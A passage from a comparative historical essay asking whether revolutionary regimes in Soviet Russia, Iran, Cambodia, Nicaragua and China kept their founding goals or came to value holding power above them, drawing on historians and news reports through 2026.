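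In two days the party gave way on its economic programme and tightened its political control. Alexander Berkman, an American anarchist who had been in Russia, saw this as proof of what the Bolsheviks really valued. In *The Kronstadt Rebellion*, he accuses them of being ready to sacrifice communism itself while refusing free soviets to their own people. Petrichenko makes much the same charge in *The Truth About Kronstadt*, which gives the rebels' side.

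Fear of attack explains part of what the party did. Avrich thinks Lenin and Trotsky genuinely feared that the rebels would get help from abroad. Russian exiles were already trying to assist the revolt, and the ice around the island would melt within weeks, allowing ships to bring in troops and supplies. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also finds it convincing that a successful rising would have led to a new White intervention, but rejects the Bolsheviks' account of who the rebels were. The rebels' committee included a clerk, a telephone operator, electricians and factory workers.

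The ban on factions is harder to explain this way. In *On Party Unity* (1921), the congress invoked Kronstadt and "enemy encirclement", but it also claimed that the party's enemies now regarded open White counter-revolution as hopeless and were turning to exploiting disagreements among communists. The ban therefore applied to party members, including the Workers' Opposition, which wanted trade unions to run industry, something close to the workers' control that the party had promised in 1917. One of the group's leaders, Alexander Shlyapnikov, had been the first Bolshevik commissar for labour.

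Lenin had anticipated this argument in April 1918, when he warned that the danger from "petty-bourgeois anarchy", meaning indiscipline and small owners grabbing what they could, would grow as military victory came nearer. For a leader who believes this, no victory would be enough to make him safe. Lenin may have believed it sincerely, and Kronstadt would have seemed to confirm it. But he also expected courts to replace shooting on the spot as fighting gave way to administration.

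The events after March 1921 are more telling than those of the month itself. Within two years the government had crushed the revolts, agriculture was recovering and foreign governments were trading with Russia. Under the press decree, newspapers should then have become free again. Instead the government created a permanent censorship office, Glavlit, in June 1922, and that summer it put leading Socialist Revolutionaries on trial. It also replaced the Cheka with a new political police, the GPU, under the same chief, and kept the ban on factions.

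The party did relax its control over other areas of life, where doing so did not create a rival for power. New Politics' *Beyond Kronstadt* stresses the cultural experiment and wider rights of the NEP years, and uses them to question whether Stalin's dictatorship was inevitable.

### The return to the economic goal

Berkman's reading is more persuasive for the years up to 1928 than for those that followed. By 1928 the party had given up its economic programme to survive, and had kept its power. In 1929 Joseph Stalin, by then the dominant leader, ended the compromise with the peasants. Local officials and brigades from the cities pushed households into collective farms, which pooled their land, tools and animals. In December he called for the elimination of the kulaks, the better-off peasants, as a class. The police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931.

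Peasants slaughtered their livestock rather than hand it over, and they fought back. The historian Lynne Viola, using political police records, reports more than 13,000 mass disturbances in 1930. In March that year Stalin published an article blaming local officials for excesses, and within months the share of households in collective farms fell from over half to about a quarter as peasants left. The government then resumed collectivization, and by 1932 it had brought in more than 60% of households. Famine followed in 1932–33 and killed more than five million people. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way count the famine in Ukraine among the most horrific tragedies for which revolutionary regimes were responsible.

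The retreat of March 1930 repeated that of 1921 on a smaller scale. Each time, the party made concessions when peasant resistance became dangerous and resumed its program when it felt strong enough. This is consistent with a party that still wanted a socialist economy and saw compromise as a delay. In 1929 no White army or legal opposition threatened it, and leaving the peasants alone would probably have been safer in the short run. Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, argued for a similar policy and lost his place in the leadership.

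But there were other motives for collectivisation. Peasants had sold the state too little grain in the winter of 1927–28, and collective farms made grain easier to take. They also gave the party a hold over villages that it had barely governed. Stalin expected war, and in February 1931 he told factory managers that Russia was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up within ten years or be crushed. Because collectivisation served the founding programme, the defence of the country and Stalin's own power, the policy alone doesn't show which mattered most to him.

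The table sets the main promises against what the party did at each stage.

| Promise of 1917 | 1917–1920 | After March 1921 | By 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections and soviet democracy | The party closes the Constituent Assembly and pushes its rivals out of the soviets | Rivals stay shut out, and the party bans its own factions | Stalin dominates a one-party state |
| Workers' control | Managers replace factory committees | Managers stay in charge | Managers stay in charge |
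| Land for peasants to farm as they choose | Peasants hold the land but lose much of the harvest | Peasants pay a tax and sell the surplus | Collective farms absorb most holdings |
| Peace | The party leaves the world war and fights a civil war | The party makes treaties with most neighbours | Russia is at peace abroad |
| End of private capital | The state takes over banks and industry | Private trade and small firms return | The state has closed nearly all private business |

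Soviet democracy and workers' control were displaced and never recovered. The end of private capital was only postponed. When threatened, the party restored the peasants' freedom to farm as they chose, but it later destroyed that freedom in pursuit of an older aim.

How much of the founding goal came back in 1929 is also debatable. Marxists wanted to abolish private property to end the exploitation of workers and peasants. Avrich quotes a 1922 police report in which peasants complained that the communists were planning serfdom for them, and many peasants in the 1930s called the collective farm a second serfdom. The party achieved public ownership, which had been a means to emancipation, but emancipation moved ever further into the future. Stalin could still have believed it would come.

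### War or doctrine

Historians have long disagreed about whether war and isolation produced the dictatorship or whether it followed from what the Bolsheviks already believed. E. H. Carr, whose history of Soviet Russia began to appear in 1950, stressed circumstances. He worked from decrees, congress records and newspapers, in which the leaders often seem to be improvising from one emergency to the next. Trotsky took a similar position in exile. In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936) he blamed Russia's poverty and the failure of revolutions elsewhere, and described the ban on factions as an exceptional measure that the party had meant to lift. He had helped build the dictatorship, so he had an interest in this account. In 1920, while still in power, he had written that terror was in principle no different from armed insurrection.

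Richard Pipes, in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), emphasises Lenin's ideas and how early the dictatorial measures came. *What's the context?* (2017), on the UK government's history blog, supports him on the Cheka, saying that Lenin had already concluded that the revolution would need a coercive organisation to neutralise political opposition. Brinton, writing from the libertarian left in *The Bolsheviks and Workers' Control*, makes a similar case about industry, arguing that the party's attitude to the factory committees mattered as much as the later civil war. The anarchist Voline, in *The Unknown Revolution* (1947), says that Kronstadt began quarrelling with the new government almost immediately after the revolution, over how much independence local soviets should have.

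The two sides disagree partly because they explain different decisions. Carr's approach explains grain requisitioning and the scale of the killing in 1918 well, but it explains the factory committees and censorship after 1922 poorly. Pipes's approach has trouble with the 1920s, because a doctrine that required dictatorship from the start does not explain why the party allowed so much private trade and artistic freedom in those years.

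Lenin wrote in April 1918 that a socialist revolution was inconceivable without civil war. He expected his programme to provoke the counterrevolutionary reaction and went ahead anyway, and in that sense Bolshevik doctrine helped cause the war. But doctrine didn't determine how long the war would last, how many foreign armies would join it or how ruined the country would be at the end, and all of these affected what the party became.

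### How the five explanations fare

A continuing threat explains the Red Terror and much of the party's conduct up to the fall of Kronstadt, but it explains why political controls outlasted the danger only if one accepts Lenin's view that victory itself was dangerous. The unfinished-task explanation fits the economic record well, since the leaders kept their power through the NEP and then used it to carry out the programme they had shelved.

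Inertia played a smaller part. The Cheka did take over methods and some staff from the tsar's secret police, and its successors lasted until the end of the Soviet Union. But party leaders kept finding uses for the police, and they used the ban on factions against one group of critics after another.

A change of goal is the hardest of the five to judge. If the Bolsheviks had come to value power above everything else, they should have been willing to sacrifice their programme to protect it. They did so in 1921, but in 1929 they risked their power for the programme. The loss of soviet democracy doesn't settle the matter either. Lenin backed the soviets in 1917 partly because he expected to win a majority in them. If he valued them only as a route to socialism, he replaced one means with another, party rule, and his terminal goal didn't change. The Kronstadt sailors, however, saw free soviets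 as a large part of the revolution's purpose.

The party grew from about 24,000 members in early 1917 to over 700,000 by March 1921 and some 3.5 million, counting candidates, at the start of 1933. This growth cannot explain the loss of soviet democracy, because the founders were in full control when it happened, and Lenin drafted the resolution against factions.

The party's changing membership matters more in explaining Stalin's rise. He became general secretary in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. In 1924 the party admitted more than 200,000 recruits, mostly factory workers, who had taken no part in its earlier debates. Officials who owed Stalin their posts helped to vote down Trotsky and later Bukharin, and the ban on factions kept older members from organising against him. In an extract in Marxistarkiv's *Fraktionsförbudet i SUKP 1921*, the economist Charles Bettelheim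 describes how, after Lenin's death, the majority in the leadership, and sometimes the secretariat alone, came to claim the sole right to decide what members could properly discuss.

New members therefore help explain how Stalin could force through collectivisation against the advice of other founders, but not where the aim came from. Stalin was a founder too, and had sat in the first Bolshevik government as commissar for nationalities. The police shot nine of that government's fifteen members, but only in 1937 and 1938, when collective farms already covered nearly the whole country.

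## Iran since 1979

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini led the revolution that overthrew the shah in 1979, and he set up a state to apply Islamic law. In January 1988 he wrote that government took precedence over most of that law, including its rules on prayer. Historians therefore have a written statement of his priorities, whereas they have to infer Lenin's and Stalin's from their conduct, because both men presented nearly every measure as a step towards the society they had promised.

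### Government as a means

Khomeini had worked out his doctrine of rule by the jurist (*velayat-e faqih* in Persian) in exile, in thirteen lectures to seminary students in Najaf, Iraq, early in 1970. *Islamic Government* (2004) is an English edition of the lectures. Most Iranians are Twelver Shia Muslims, who believe that the twelfth imam, the rightful leader of the community, has been in hiding since the ninth century. Few senior clerics thought that anyone else could claim the imam's full authority to rule. Khomeini answered that Islamic law includes taxes, criminal penalties and duties of defence, which somebody has to carry out. He argued that God could not have meant these to lapse for a thousand years, so jurists, the experts in Islamic law, must govern until the imam returns.

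In the lectures, Khomeini told his students that office is worth having only because it lets a ruler apply the law and establish justice. He treated government as an instrumental goal that served the terminal goal of an Islamic social order.

Khomeini's conduct in 1979 partly supports this. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Constitution of the Islamic Republic*, he was reportedly ready that June to accept a draft constitution that gave clerics only a limited role, similar to their role under Iran's constitution of 1907. Liberals in the provisional government insisted that an elected assembly approve the draft first. Clerics came to dominate the assembly and rewrote the text around rule by the jurist. But Khomeini may have expected to hold real authority under either version.

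Article 4 of the final text, in the Foundation for Iranian Studies translation, requires all laws and the rest of the constitution to be based on "Islamic criteria". A Guardian Council of six Islamic jurists and six lawyers reviews every bill, and the jurists can veto any that conflicts with Islam. The leader had to be a *marja*, one of the few clerics whose rulings ordinary believers follow in daily life. Hossein-Ali Montazeri, who presided over the assembly, said the main objective was to end the old division between political and religious authority. The constitution also committed the state to abolishing poverty, expelling imperialism and supporting the oppressed everywhere.

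### The dispute over working conditions

These aims soon conflicted. The Guardian Council vetoed bills to redistribute land, nationalise foreign trade and regulate labour, because its jurists thought the bills violated property rights and Islamic contract law. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, asked Khomeini to overrule the council in October 1981 and again in January 1983. Khomeini refused the first time and gave only partial help the second.

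In late 1987 the minister of labour asked whether the government could impose conditions on private employers in return for the public services they used. On 7 December Khomeini answered that it could. When the Guardian Council asked him to clarify, he extended the answer to everything under government control. Iran Data Portal's *Admonition to Ayatollah Khamenei on the Limits of the Valiye Faqih's Authority* collects the exchange. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times' *Khomeini Settles Dispute* reported that he had let the prime minister change regulations on utilities, banks and labour organisations without parliament's approval.

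Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, tried to calm the jurists in a sermon on 1 January 1988. He said the state could stop an employer from cutting wages or lengthening hours, but only within the accepted framework of Islamic rulings.

Khomeini rebuked Khamenei five days later. In his *Letter to President Khamenei* (Iran Data Portal, 1988), he wrote that government is one of Islam's primary laws and outranks all the secondary ones, "even prayer and fasting and the hajj pilgrimage". If Khamenei were right, he argued, the state could not take a house to build a road, conscript soldiers, charge customs duties or control prices, all of which it was already doing. He added that a ruler could close mosques when necessary, cancel the state's own contracts, temporarily suspend the pilgrimage to Mecca, and forbid any act, devotional or not, for as long as it harmed the interests of Islam.

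Khomeini's standard in this letter was the interest of Islam and of the country, and the letter arose from a dispute over whether a government could protect workers. People often summarise the ruling as "the survival of the regime comes first", but it was on other occasions that he called preserving the Islamic system one of the highest duties.

### The Expediency Council and a less senior leader

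On 6 February 1988 Khomeini created the Expediency Council to apply the principle. Its Persian name refers to the interest of "the system", a word that can mean the Islamic order or the people running it. The council's members were the six jurists of the Guardian Council and other officials. They decided by simple majority whether a bill that the jurists had rejected should become law anyway, so officials could now openly outvote religious objections.

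The Expediency Council did use this power for its original purpose, which was to resolve a deadlock between parliament and the Guardian Council over a labour law. It confirmed an amended version on 12 November 1990, according to Iran Data Portal's *Labor Law* (1990). That exception to the jurists' reading of Islam has lasted for decades, but the law protects employees and does little to keep a ruler in office.

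The change to the leader's qualifications looks more like displacement. Montazeri, Khomeini's chosen successor, was one of the few very senior clerics who supported rule by the jurist. He lost the succession in March 1989 after protesting against the mass execution of political prisoners. A committee was then revising the constitution, and in May Khomeini advised it to drop the requirement that the leader be a marja. He died on 3 June, and the next day the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, elected Khamenei by 60 votes out of 74. Khamenei was not a marja, and voters did not approve the amended constitution until 28 July, so he did not meet the written requirement in force when he was elected.

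The practical case for this was that most of the remaining senior clerics rejected the doctrine of rule by the jurist, so keeping the old requirement might have handed the state to someone who did not believe in the doctrine. But the change separated political office from the highest religious rank again. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, this arguably created a new dualism, close to what Montazeri had said the constitution should abolish. Benedetti (2024), in *The Islamic Republic in Iran*, writes that the amendments "somehow disavowed" the constitution-making of 1979.

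It is less clear whether the revision also made Khomeini's ruling permanent. WikiShia's *Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran* lists the adoption of "absolute" guardianship among the changes, but Encyclopaedia Iranica says the revision did not explicitly endorse it.

### The Revolutionary Guard

Khomeini founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in 1979 because he did not trust the shah's officers to defend the new government. The Guard began as a militia of a few thousand men, but Iraq invaded in September 1980, and by the last years of the war it had several hundred thousand men and its own ground, air and naval forces. Up to this point, Iran's history closely matches the theory that war strengthens revolutionary regimes.

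After the war ended in August 1988, the Guard did not return to its old size or role. Rafsanjani, who became president in 1989, encouraged it to help rebuild the country. Its engineering arm, Khatam al-Anbiya, later won contracts for dams, roads, pipelines and gas fields. In 2009 a consortium linked to the Guard bought a controlling stake in the national telecommunications company. International sanctions probably helped its businesses by driving away foreign competitors. In his will Khomeini had urged the armed forces to stay out of politics, but former Guard commanders have since become ministers and speakers of parliament.

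Inertia does not explain this well, because the Guard sought new money and new work after the war. This could reflect a change of goal, but it could also reflect an unfinished task, since the constitution charges the Guard with protecting the revolution and its achievements, which has no end point. The Guard's commanders can sincerely regard a dam contract as funding for that mission, and financial records cannot show whether they do.

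### Aims that made the state less safe

The Islamic Republic also kept some founding commitments that have badly harmed it. In November 1979 students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and with Khomeini's support they held 52 hostages for 444 days. Iraq attacked during the crisis, when Iran's American-equipped forces badly needed American spare parts. In 1982, after Iran had driven the Iraqis out of most of its territory, Khomeini could have sought a ceasefire, but he sent the army into Iraq, and the war lasted six more years.

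Hostility to Israel is perhaps the clearest example. The two countries share no border and cooperated under the shah, yet Iran's leaders have spent decades arming Israel's enemies, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon, and have accepted sanctions and military attacks as a result. They also came to defend the policy on security grounds, as a way of keeping wars far from Iran, but a government seeking only safety would hardly have made an enemy of Israel in the first place.

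Iran has compromised on its hostility to both the United States and Israel when under pressure. It secretly bought American missiles in 1985 and 1986, some through Israel, because it needed them for its war against Iraq. It also signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2015.

Khomeini called for compulsory veiling within weeks of taking power. Women marched against it, but by 1983 the penalty for going without a veil was up to 74 lashes. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. According to AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026), security forces killed more than 500 people in the protests that followed, and the authorities then eased enforcement to keep the peace.

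Parliament passed a harsher veil law anyway. In December 2024 the Supreme National Security Council, a body created by the 1989 revision, put the law on hold for fear of unrest. This is the clearest example of Khomeini's principle since 1988, because a security body suspended a religious rule.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed many top Iranian commanders, including the head of the Guard. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. In January 2026 protests over a collapsing currency grew into nationwide calls to overthrow the Islamic Republic, and the authorities killed thousands of people.

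Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February. An Israeli strike that day killed Khamenei, who had led the country for almost 37 years. His son Mojtaba, badly wounded in the strikes, succeeded him. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed an initial deal. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States waived sanctions. But talks for a final agreement by 17 August failed, and by September Iran was under a naval blockade and facing American attacks again.

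The conflict was still unresolved in early December. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted to end the war permanently and thought some American and Iranian demands overlapped. On the same day, the commander of the Guard's navy promised to break the blockade and sink American ships that came near. Iran's continued hostility to the United States is now poor evidence of ideology, because any government would be hostile to a country blockading its ports.

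Power has moved away from the supreme leader's office, which Khomeini's doctrine placed at the centre. Six months into the war, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) wrote in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* that Iranians had neither seen nor heard their new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. By November, six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026). Stephen N R (2026) reports in *Unseen for nine months* that clerics in Qom, Iran's main centre of religious learning, have recognised Mojtaba as a marja. The 1979 constitution required a cleric to hold that rank before becoming leader, but Mojtaba received it months after taking office.

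The veil is still compulsory by law, but Kaviani found in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that the patrols have largely disappeared and uncovered hair is common, though the change is uneven and contested. The leadership disagrees about whether to reverse it. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, Mojtaba's father-in-law, said in September that officials could not act "as we ought to because of wartime conditions". The hardline newspaper Kayhan called the removal of headscarves a "security threat", as AP reported, and the new head of the Basij, the Guard's volunteer militia, wanted the matter handled without harming internal cohesion. So even officials who want the rule enforced now defend it partly as a security measure, though perhaps only because that argument is the most likely to persuade generals.

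### Two readings of the 1988 ruling

On one reading, the ruling replaced the religious goal with the state. Jansen took this view within weeks, in *Asserting His Authority, Khomeini Rewrites Koran*, a newspaper article of 31 January 1988. He called the ruling heresy and attributed it to delusions of grandeur. But Jansen's version lets the ruler close mosques "whenever he sees fit", while the Iran Data Portal translation limits this to times of necessity. Jansen also predicted that there would be no compromise in the war with Iraq. Khomeini accepted a ceasefire less than six months later and compared the decision to drinking poison.

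On the other reading, Khomeini meant that the state is a means of applying Islamic law, and that protecting the state protects the law because nobody can apply it without an Islamic state. He had reasoned this way since 1970. For years he also resisted overruling the jurists, which suggests he was not looking for an excuse to set religion aside.

This argument is stronger for criminal penalties and a compulsory veil, which need a state, than for prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, which Shia Muslims had kept up for centuries without a jurist in power. Khomeini could reply that a hostile government might attack religious practice, as the shah's father had when he banned the veil in 1936. But the need to protect Islamic law justifies overriding a rule only when the state is in real danger, and Khomeini also claimed the power to override rules for roads and customs duties. In much of the letter,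 he was simply claiming the ordinary powers of a modern state.

His time limits offer a better test. A ruler who suspends a duty as a means should restore it when the need passes. In 1987 a clash in Mecca killed hundreds of people, most of them Iranians, and led to a quarrel between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Iran sent no pilgrims from 1988 to 1990, then sent them again in 1991 after the two governments had restored relations. *Hijab in Iran*, a Persian-language report by Vahid Pourostad of Radio Farda, describes a smaller case, contrasting the state's tolerance of unveiled women at its own rallies during the 40 days of fighting in 2026 with its action against cafés in the following weeks. Both cases favour the instrumental reading, though neither restoration put the rulers at much risk.

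The time limits are weak because the ruler decides when they expire and, like Lenin after the civil war, can always see another threat.

More telling evidence would come from cases where the state was safe and only its rulers stood to lose. For example, the Assembly of Experts can dismiss a leader who lacks the required qualities, but it has never done so. The Expediency Council's full record would also help if it showed whether the council set religious objections aside mainly for public needs, as with the labour law, or mainly to protect officeholders. If the present war ends in a secure peace, officials will lose their stated reason for not enforcing the veil. Enforcing it then, despite the risk of new protests, would suggest that the religious aim still guides them, while quietly dropping it would suggest that it does not. Either outcome would be better evidence about the generals and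 officials now in charge than about Khomeini, who made his ruling when most of them were young men fighting Iraq.

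## Cambodia, Nicaragua and China

The histories of Russia and Iran partly support a familiar account of why revolutionaries abandon their goals. Their radical measures make enemies, and fear of those enemies leads them to give up their goals to stay safe. Cambodia, Nicaragua and China each departed from this account at a different point. Cambodia's rulers made a powerful enemy but gave up none of their goals. Nicaragua's rulers gave up much of their programme under attack, but then gave up power as well. China's Communist Party did drop a central economic goal and keep power, but almost thirty years after its victory, when nobody was close to overthrowing it.

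### Cambodia, 1975 to 1979

The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists led by Pol Pot, captured the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 after five years of civil war. According to the Living History Forum's *Beneath a Beautiful Piece of Cloth*, they wanted to rid Cambodian life of subservience, exploitation and hierarchy. Chandler's *Epitaph for the Khmer Rouge* describes how soldiers within a week drove city dwellers at gunpoint into the countryside to work on the land. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease in less than four years.

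Even Chinese communists found parts of the Khmer Rouge's programme extreme. *The Chinese Communist Party's Relationship with the Khmer Rouge in the 1970s* (Wang, 2018) draws on the memoirs of Chinese officials who visited. The Chinese party had first lowered rents, then given land to the peasants, and only later merged it into collective farms, whereas the Khmer Rouge went straight to co-operatives. China had printed banknotes for them, but Pol Pot told his visitors that barter was working well.

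Security was one of the regime's motives from the start. Ieng Sary, who handled its foreign relations, told Chinese guests that emptying Phnom Penh would turn it into a new city, foil enemy agents posing as civilians, ease the food shortage and destroy support for Prince Norodom Sihanouk, the former ruler. The evacuation served both the programme and the party's control, but the two conflicted in the regime's conduct towards Vietnam.

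Vietnam was several times larger than Cambodia and had one of the most experienced armies in the world. *The Third Indochina War* (Nguyen and Asselin, 2024) describes their border dispute as "by no means irreconcilable". In August 1975 Vietnam returned an island it had seized. But in 1977, as Pol Pot's faction gained full control, Cambodian raids grew more frequent and brutal. Fighting in September caused as many as 1,000 Vietnamese civilian casualties, according to Country Studies' *The Fall of Democratic Kampuchea*. In December Vietnamese troops advanced to within 24 miles of Phnom Penh as a warning, then withdrew. Cambodia broke off diplomatic relations, and Pol Pot declared a victory greater than that of 1975.

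A government that cared most about its own survival had a fairly clear way out. On 5 February 1978 Vietnam proposed that both armies pull back five kilometres from the border, open negotiations and accept international supervision. Phnom Penh refused. In the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1978), analysts judged that Cambodia could ease the tension without talks by reducing its provocations. Vietnam had reason to hold back, since another incursion might push China to give Cambodia more support. The Khmer Rouge could have stopped the raids, relied on China's protection and kept their best troops on the eastern border. Laos, the other small country bordering Vietnam, had signed a friendship treaty with Vietnam in July 1977, and the Laotian communists are still in power.

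Pol Pot had explained his plan to Mao Zedong's successor, Hua Guofeng, a few months earlier. In the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Hua Guofeng and Pol Pot* (1977), he worried about a "constant threat from Vietnam" and accepted that fighting would shrink his forces. He had helped to provoke Vietnam, and his answer was to extend the revolution across Southeast Asia. Hua told him that his strategy towards his neighbours was correct. Wang finds no sign that the Chinese party ever tried to moderate the Khmer Rouge. China's embassy did warn Beijing by telegram that the Khmer Rouge had lost the people's support and could not win unless they changed, but only on 7 January 1979, when Phnom Penh was already falling.

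In May 1978 the regime's radio station broadcast a calculation that two million Cambodian troops could eliminate Vietnam's whole population if each killed thirty Vietnamese. That month commanders in the Eastern Zone, which bordered Vietnam, rebelled against Pol Pot's purges. He responded by killing as many as 100,000 people there or deporting them to near-certain death, according to Facts and Details' *Decline of the Khmer Rouge and Their Ouster by the Vietnamese*. This stripped Cambodia's most exposed border of defenders. Some of the rebels, including Heng Samrin, fled to Vietnam. Vietnam invaded on 25 December, took Phnom Penh two weeks later and made Heng Samrin head of state.

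Compromise might not have saved Pol Pot. Nguyen and Asselin cite the historian Kosal Path, who argues that Cambodia's alliance with China worried Vietnam more than the border did. Vietnamese leaders also wanted to dominate the region, and the Khmer Rouge had reason to fear becoming a Vietnamese dependency like Laos. This explains the Khmer Rouge's hostility to Vietnam, but not why they massacred villagers across the border of a much stronger country.

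Enemies affected the regime, but they didn't make it cautious. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Phnom Penh Falls to the Khmer Rouge* says one group of historians thinks the war in Vietnam left the leaders deeply suspicious, which made them more violent than other communist governments. Pol Pot also wanted personal control. As Levitsky and Way report in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Ieng Sary admitted years later that the regime had invented plots against Pol Pot to justify its purges. Ieng Sary had a strong motive to shift the blame, but if he was right, Pol Pot protected his position within the party while destroying the party's chances against Vietnam.

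The Khmer Rouge became more flexible after they lost the state. In 1981 they announced that they had dissolved their communist party, and in 1982 they joined a coalition with Sihanouk against the Vietnamese-backed government. Many outsiders took the change for show because the same men remained in command. Still, the leaders were now willing at least to appear to compromise to regain power, after refusing to compromise to keep it.

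### Nicaragua, 1979 to 1990

The Sandinista National Liberation Front overthrew the Somoza family's dictatorship in July 1979. The Sandinistas promised land reform and social programmes, but also a mixed economy and more than one political party. The Texas Observer (1990), which was sympathetic to them, credits them with a national literacy campaign, land redistribution and wider access to health care. They won the 1984 election with 67% of the vote, and their leader, Daniel Ortega, became president.

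By then the Sandinistas were at war with the Contras, rebels armed and funded by the United States who attacked from bases in Honduras and Costa Rica. The Sandinistas conscripted young men into a large army, but they also made concessions. They had first favoured state farms and co-operatives, but now gave more peasants their own plots. In 1988, when prices rose more than three-hundredfold in a year, they cut public spending sharply. In 1989 Ortega promised neighbouring governments a free election within a year if they closed the Contra bases.

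*Roots of the FSLN's Defeat*, a left-wing critique, criticizes the government for repeatedly opposing its rivals' demands and then granting them. For example, the government denounced American funding of Nicaraguan politics and then allowed it. It also released prisoners whom many of its own supporters regarded as torturers.

The Sandinistas made these concessions partly because they expected to win. According to LSE's *Daniel Ortega's latest election win in Nicaragua is rooted in his traumatic* (2017), they hoped that a fair victory would end American aid to the Contras and increase the pressure on them to stop fighting, and they did not consider that they might lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Sandinistas Conclude They Lost Touch With Populace* reports that on election night, at party headquarters, a pollster who had forecast a landslide showed Ortega a sample of 55,000 votes in which he was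 losing. Ortega asked whether the trend could be reversed, and he conceded at six in the morning. Dunkerley's *Reflections on the Nicaraguan Election* records that the opposition alliance led by Violeta Chamorro won 55% to the Sandinistas' 41%.

Ortega could have tried to stay in office. Two days after the vote, soldiers joined thousands of militants outside a meeting of the party leadership. The Los Angeles Times' *Managua Rally Urges Ortega to Stay in Power* reports that some in the crowd shouted "We've got the guns!" and urged him not to give up power. The party did have the guns, since the Sandinistas had created the army and it had never attempted a coup. EBSCO calls the defeat unprecedented, because no revolutionary government had previously risked an open multiparty election.

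But cancelling the result would have defeated the purpose of the vote, which the Sandinistas had called to end the war. It would have given Washington a strong case for funding the Contras again. Foreign observers, including former American president Jimmy Carter, had watched the election closely. The Soviet Union was cutting its aid, and communist governments across eastern Europe had just fallen.

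The Sandinistas could also accept defeat because they kept much of their power and property. According to Country Studies, before the handover on 25 April 1990 they moved the interior ministry's security forces into the army and passed laws to protect their interests. Chamorro left Ortega's brother Humberto in command of the army, and he stayed until 1995. New laws gave many poor families legal title to the confiscated land they lived on, but Sandinista leaders also took houses, farms and businesses for themselves. Nicaraguans called this *la piñata*, after the container that children break open for sweets. Ortega, who had the support of the unions and two-fifths of the voters, promised to "govern from below".

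Principle may have mattered too. El Faro, a Central American news outlet, points out that the Sandinistas handed power to a former ally against Somoza rather than to one of his associates. It also quotes Humberto Ortega, who said in 2021 that the revolution's most important result was opening "the road to democracy". He said this three decades later, and leaders find it easier to praise elections they expect to win. But after losing, the Sandinista leaders kept their word and gave up the government while they still had an army.

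The war therefore pushed the Sandinistas to compromise but did not entrench them. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Levitsky grouped Nicaragua with the revolutions that took the path of accommodation. He said the Catholic Church and private business, which the Sandinistas had not destroyed, gave a seemingly weak opposition the organisation it needed to compete.

### Ortega's return

Ortega lost two more elections before winning in November 2006 with 38% of the vote. That was enough only because an earlier pact with Arnoldo Alemán, a right-wing former president, had lowered the share needed to win. Ortega's running mate, Jaime Morales, had been a Contra negotiator, and Ortega lived in a house that the Sandinistas had confiscated from Morales. Days before the vote, Sandinista deputies backed a total ban on abortion, which pleased the church, once among their strongest critics.

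After returning to office in January 2007, Ortega abolished fees for schools and public health care. Poverty fell for about a decade, partly because of cheap Venezuelan oil. But he governed in partnership with big business and did not revive the earlier plans to transform the economy.

Ortega also made himself hard to remove. In 2009 Supreme Court judges loyal to him set aside the constitution's limits on re-election, and in 2014 the National Assembly abolished them. His wife, Rosario Murillo, became vice-president in 2017. When mass protests broke out in 2018, police and armed supporters killed more than 300 people. Before the 2021 election the authorities arrested seven people who hoped to run against him. They also jailed Hugo Torres, a former guerrilla commander who took part in the raid that freed Ortega from Somoza's prison in 1974. Torres died in custody in 2022. A constitutional reform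 in early 2025 made Murillo co-president and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, putting off the election due in November 2026.

Ortega faced no armed enemy when he began removing the limits on re-election. The Contras had demobilised by June 1990, so they cannot explain why he did it, and the protests came years later. Since 2018 he has had a more personal reason to stay in power, because losing office could mean prosecution for the killing of protesters.

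The Sandinista Front behaved differently in 1990 and 2014 partly because its membership had changed. In 1990 nine commanders shared the leadership, and Ortega could not easily have kept power without the others. Many prominent Sandinistas then left, including his former vice-president, Sergio Ramírez, who founded a rival party in 1995. By 2007 Ortega largely controlled the party, so its behaviour in 2014 mostly reflects his own decisions rather than those of a collective leadership.

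Of the revolutionary leaders considered so far, Ortega is one of the more likely to have really changed his goal. He gave up power once, then worked for sixteen years to recover it, trading away one commitment after another. An Americas Quarterly article (2025) by someone who had a small part in the 1990 election describes him as never having forgotten the "lessons" of that defeat. One lesson might have been that a leader who risks an election can lose everything he has built, which would make clinging to power a means again. But by then he had dropped so much of the programme that it is hard to say what the power was for. He could also have wanted power for himself all along and lacked the chance to keep it in 1990.

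### China after 1978

The Chinese Communist Party won its civil war in 1949, gave landlords' fields to peasants, and by the end of 1956 had gathered nearly all farming households into collectives. It also took over industry and ran it by central plan. In 1958 Mao merged the collectives into huge communes as part of the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid growth that led to a famine in which tens of millions died.

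The party did all this while facing powerful enemies. It fought American troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953, broke with the Soviet Union around 1960, and clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969. If such threats made revolutionaries give up their programme for security, the party should have done so in this period. Some provinces did retreat from the programme in 1961 and 1962 by letting households farm for themselves, but they were forced to by hunger rather than foreign threats, and Mao soon reversed the change.

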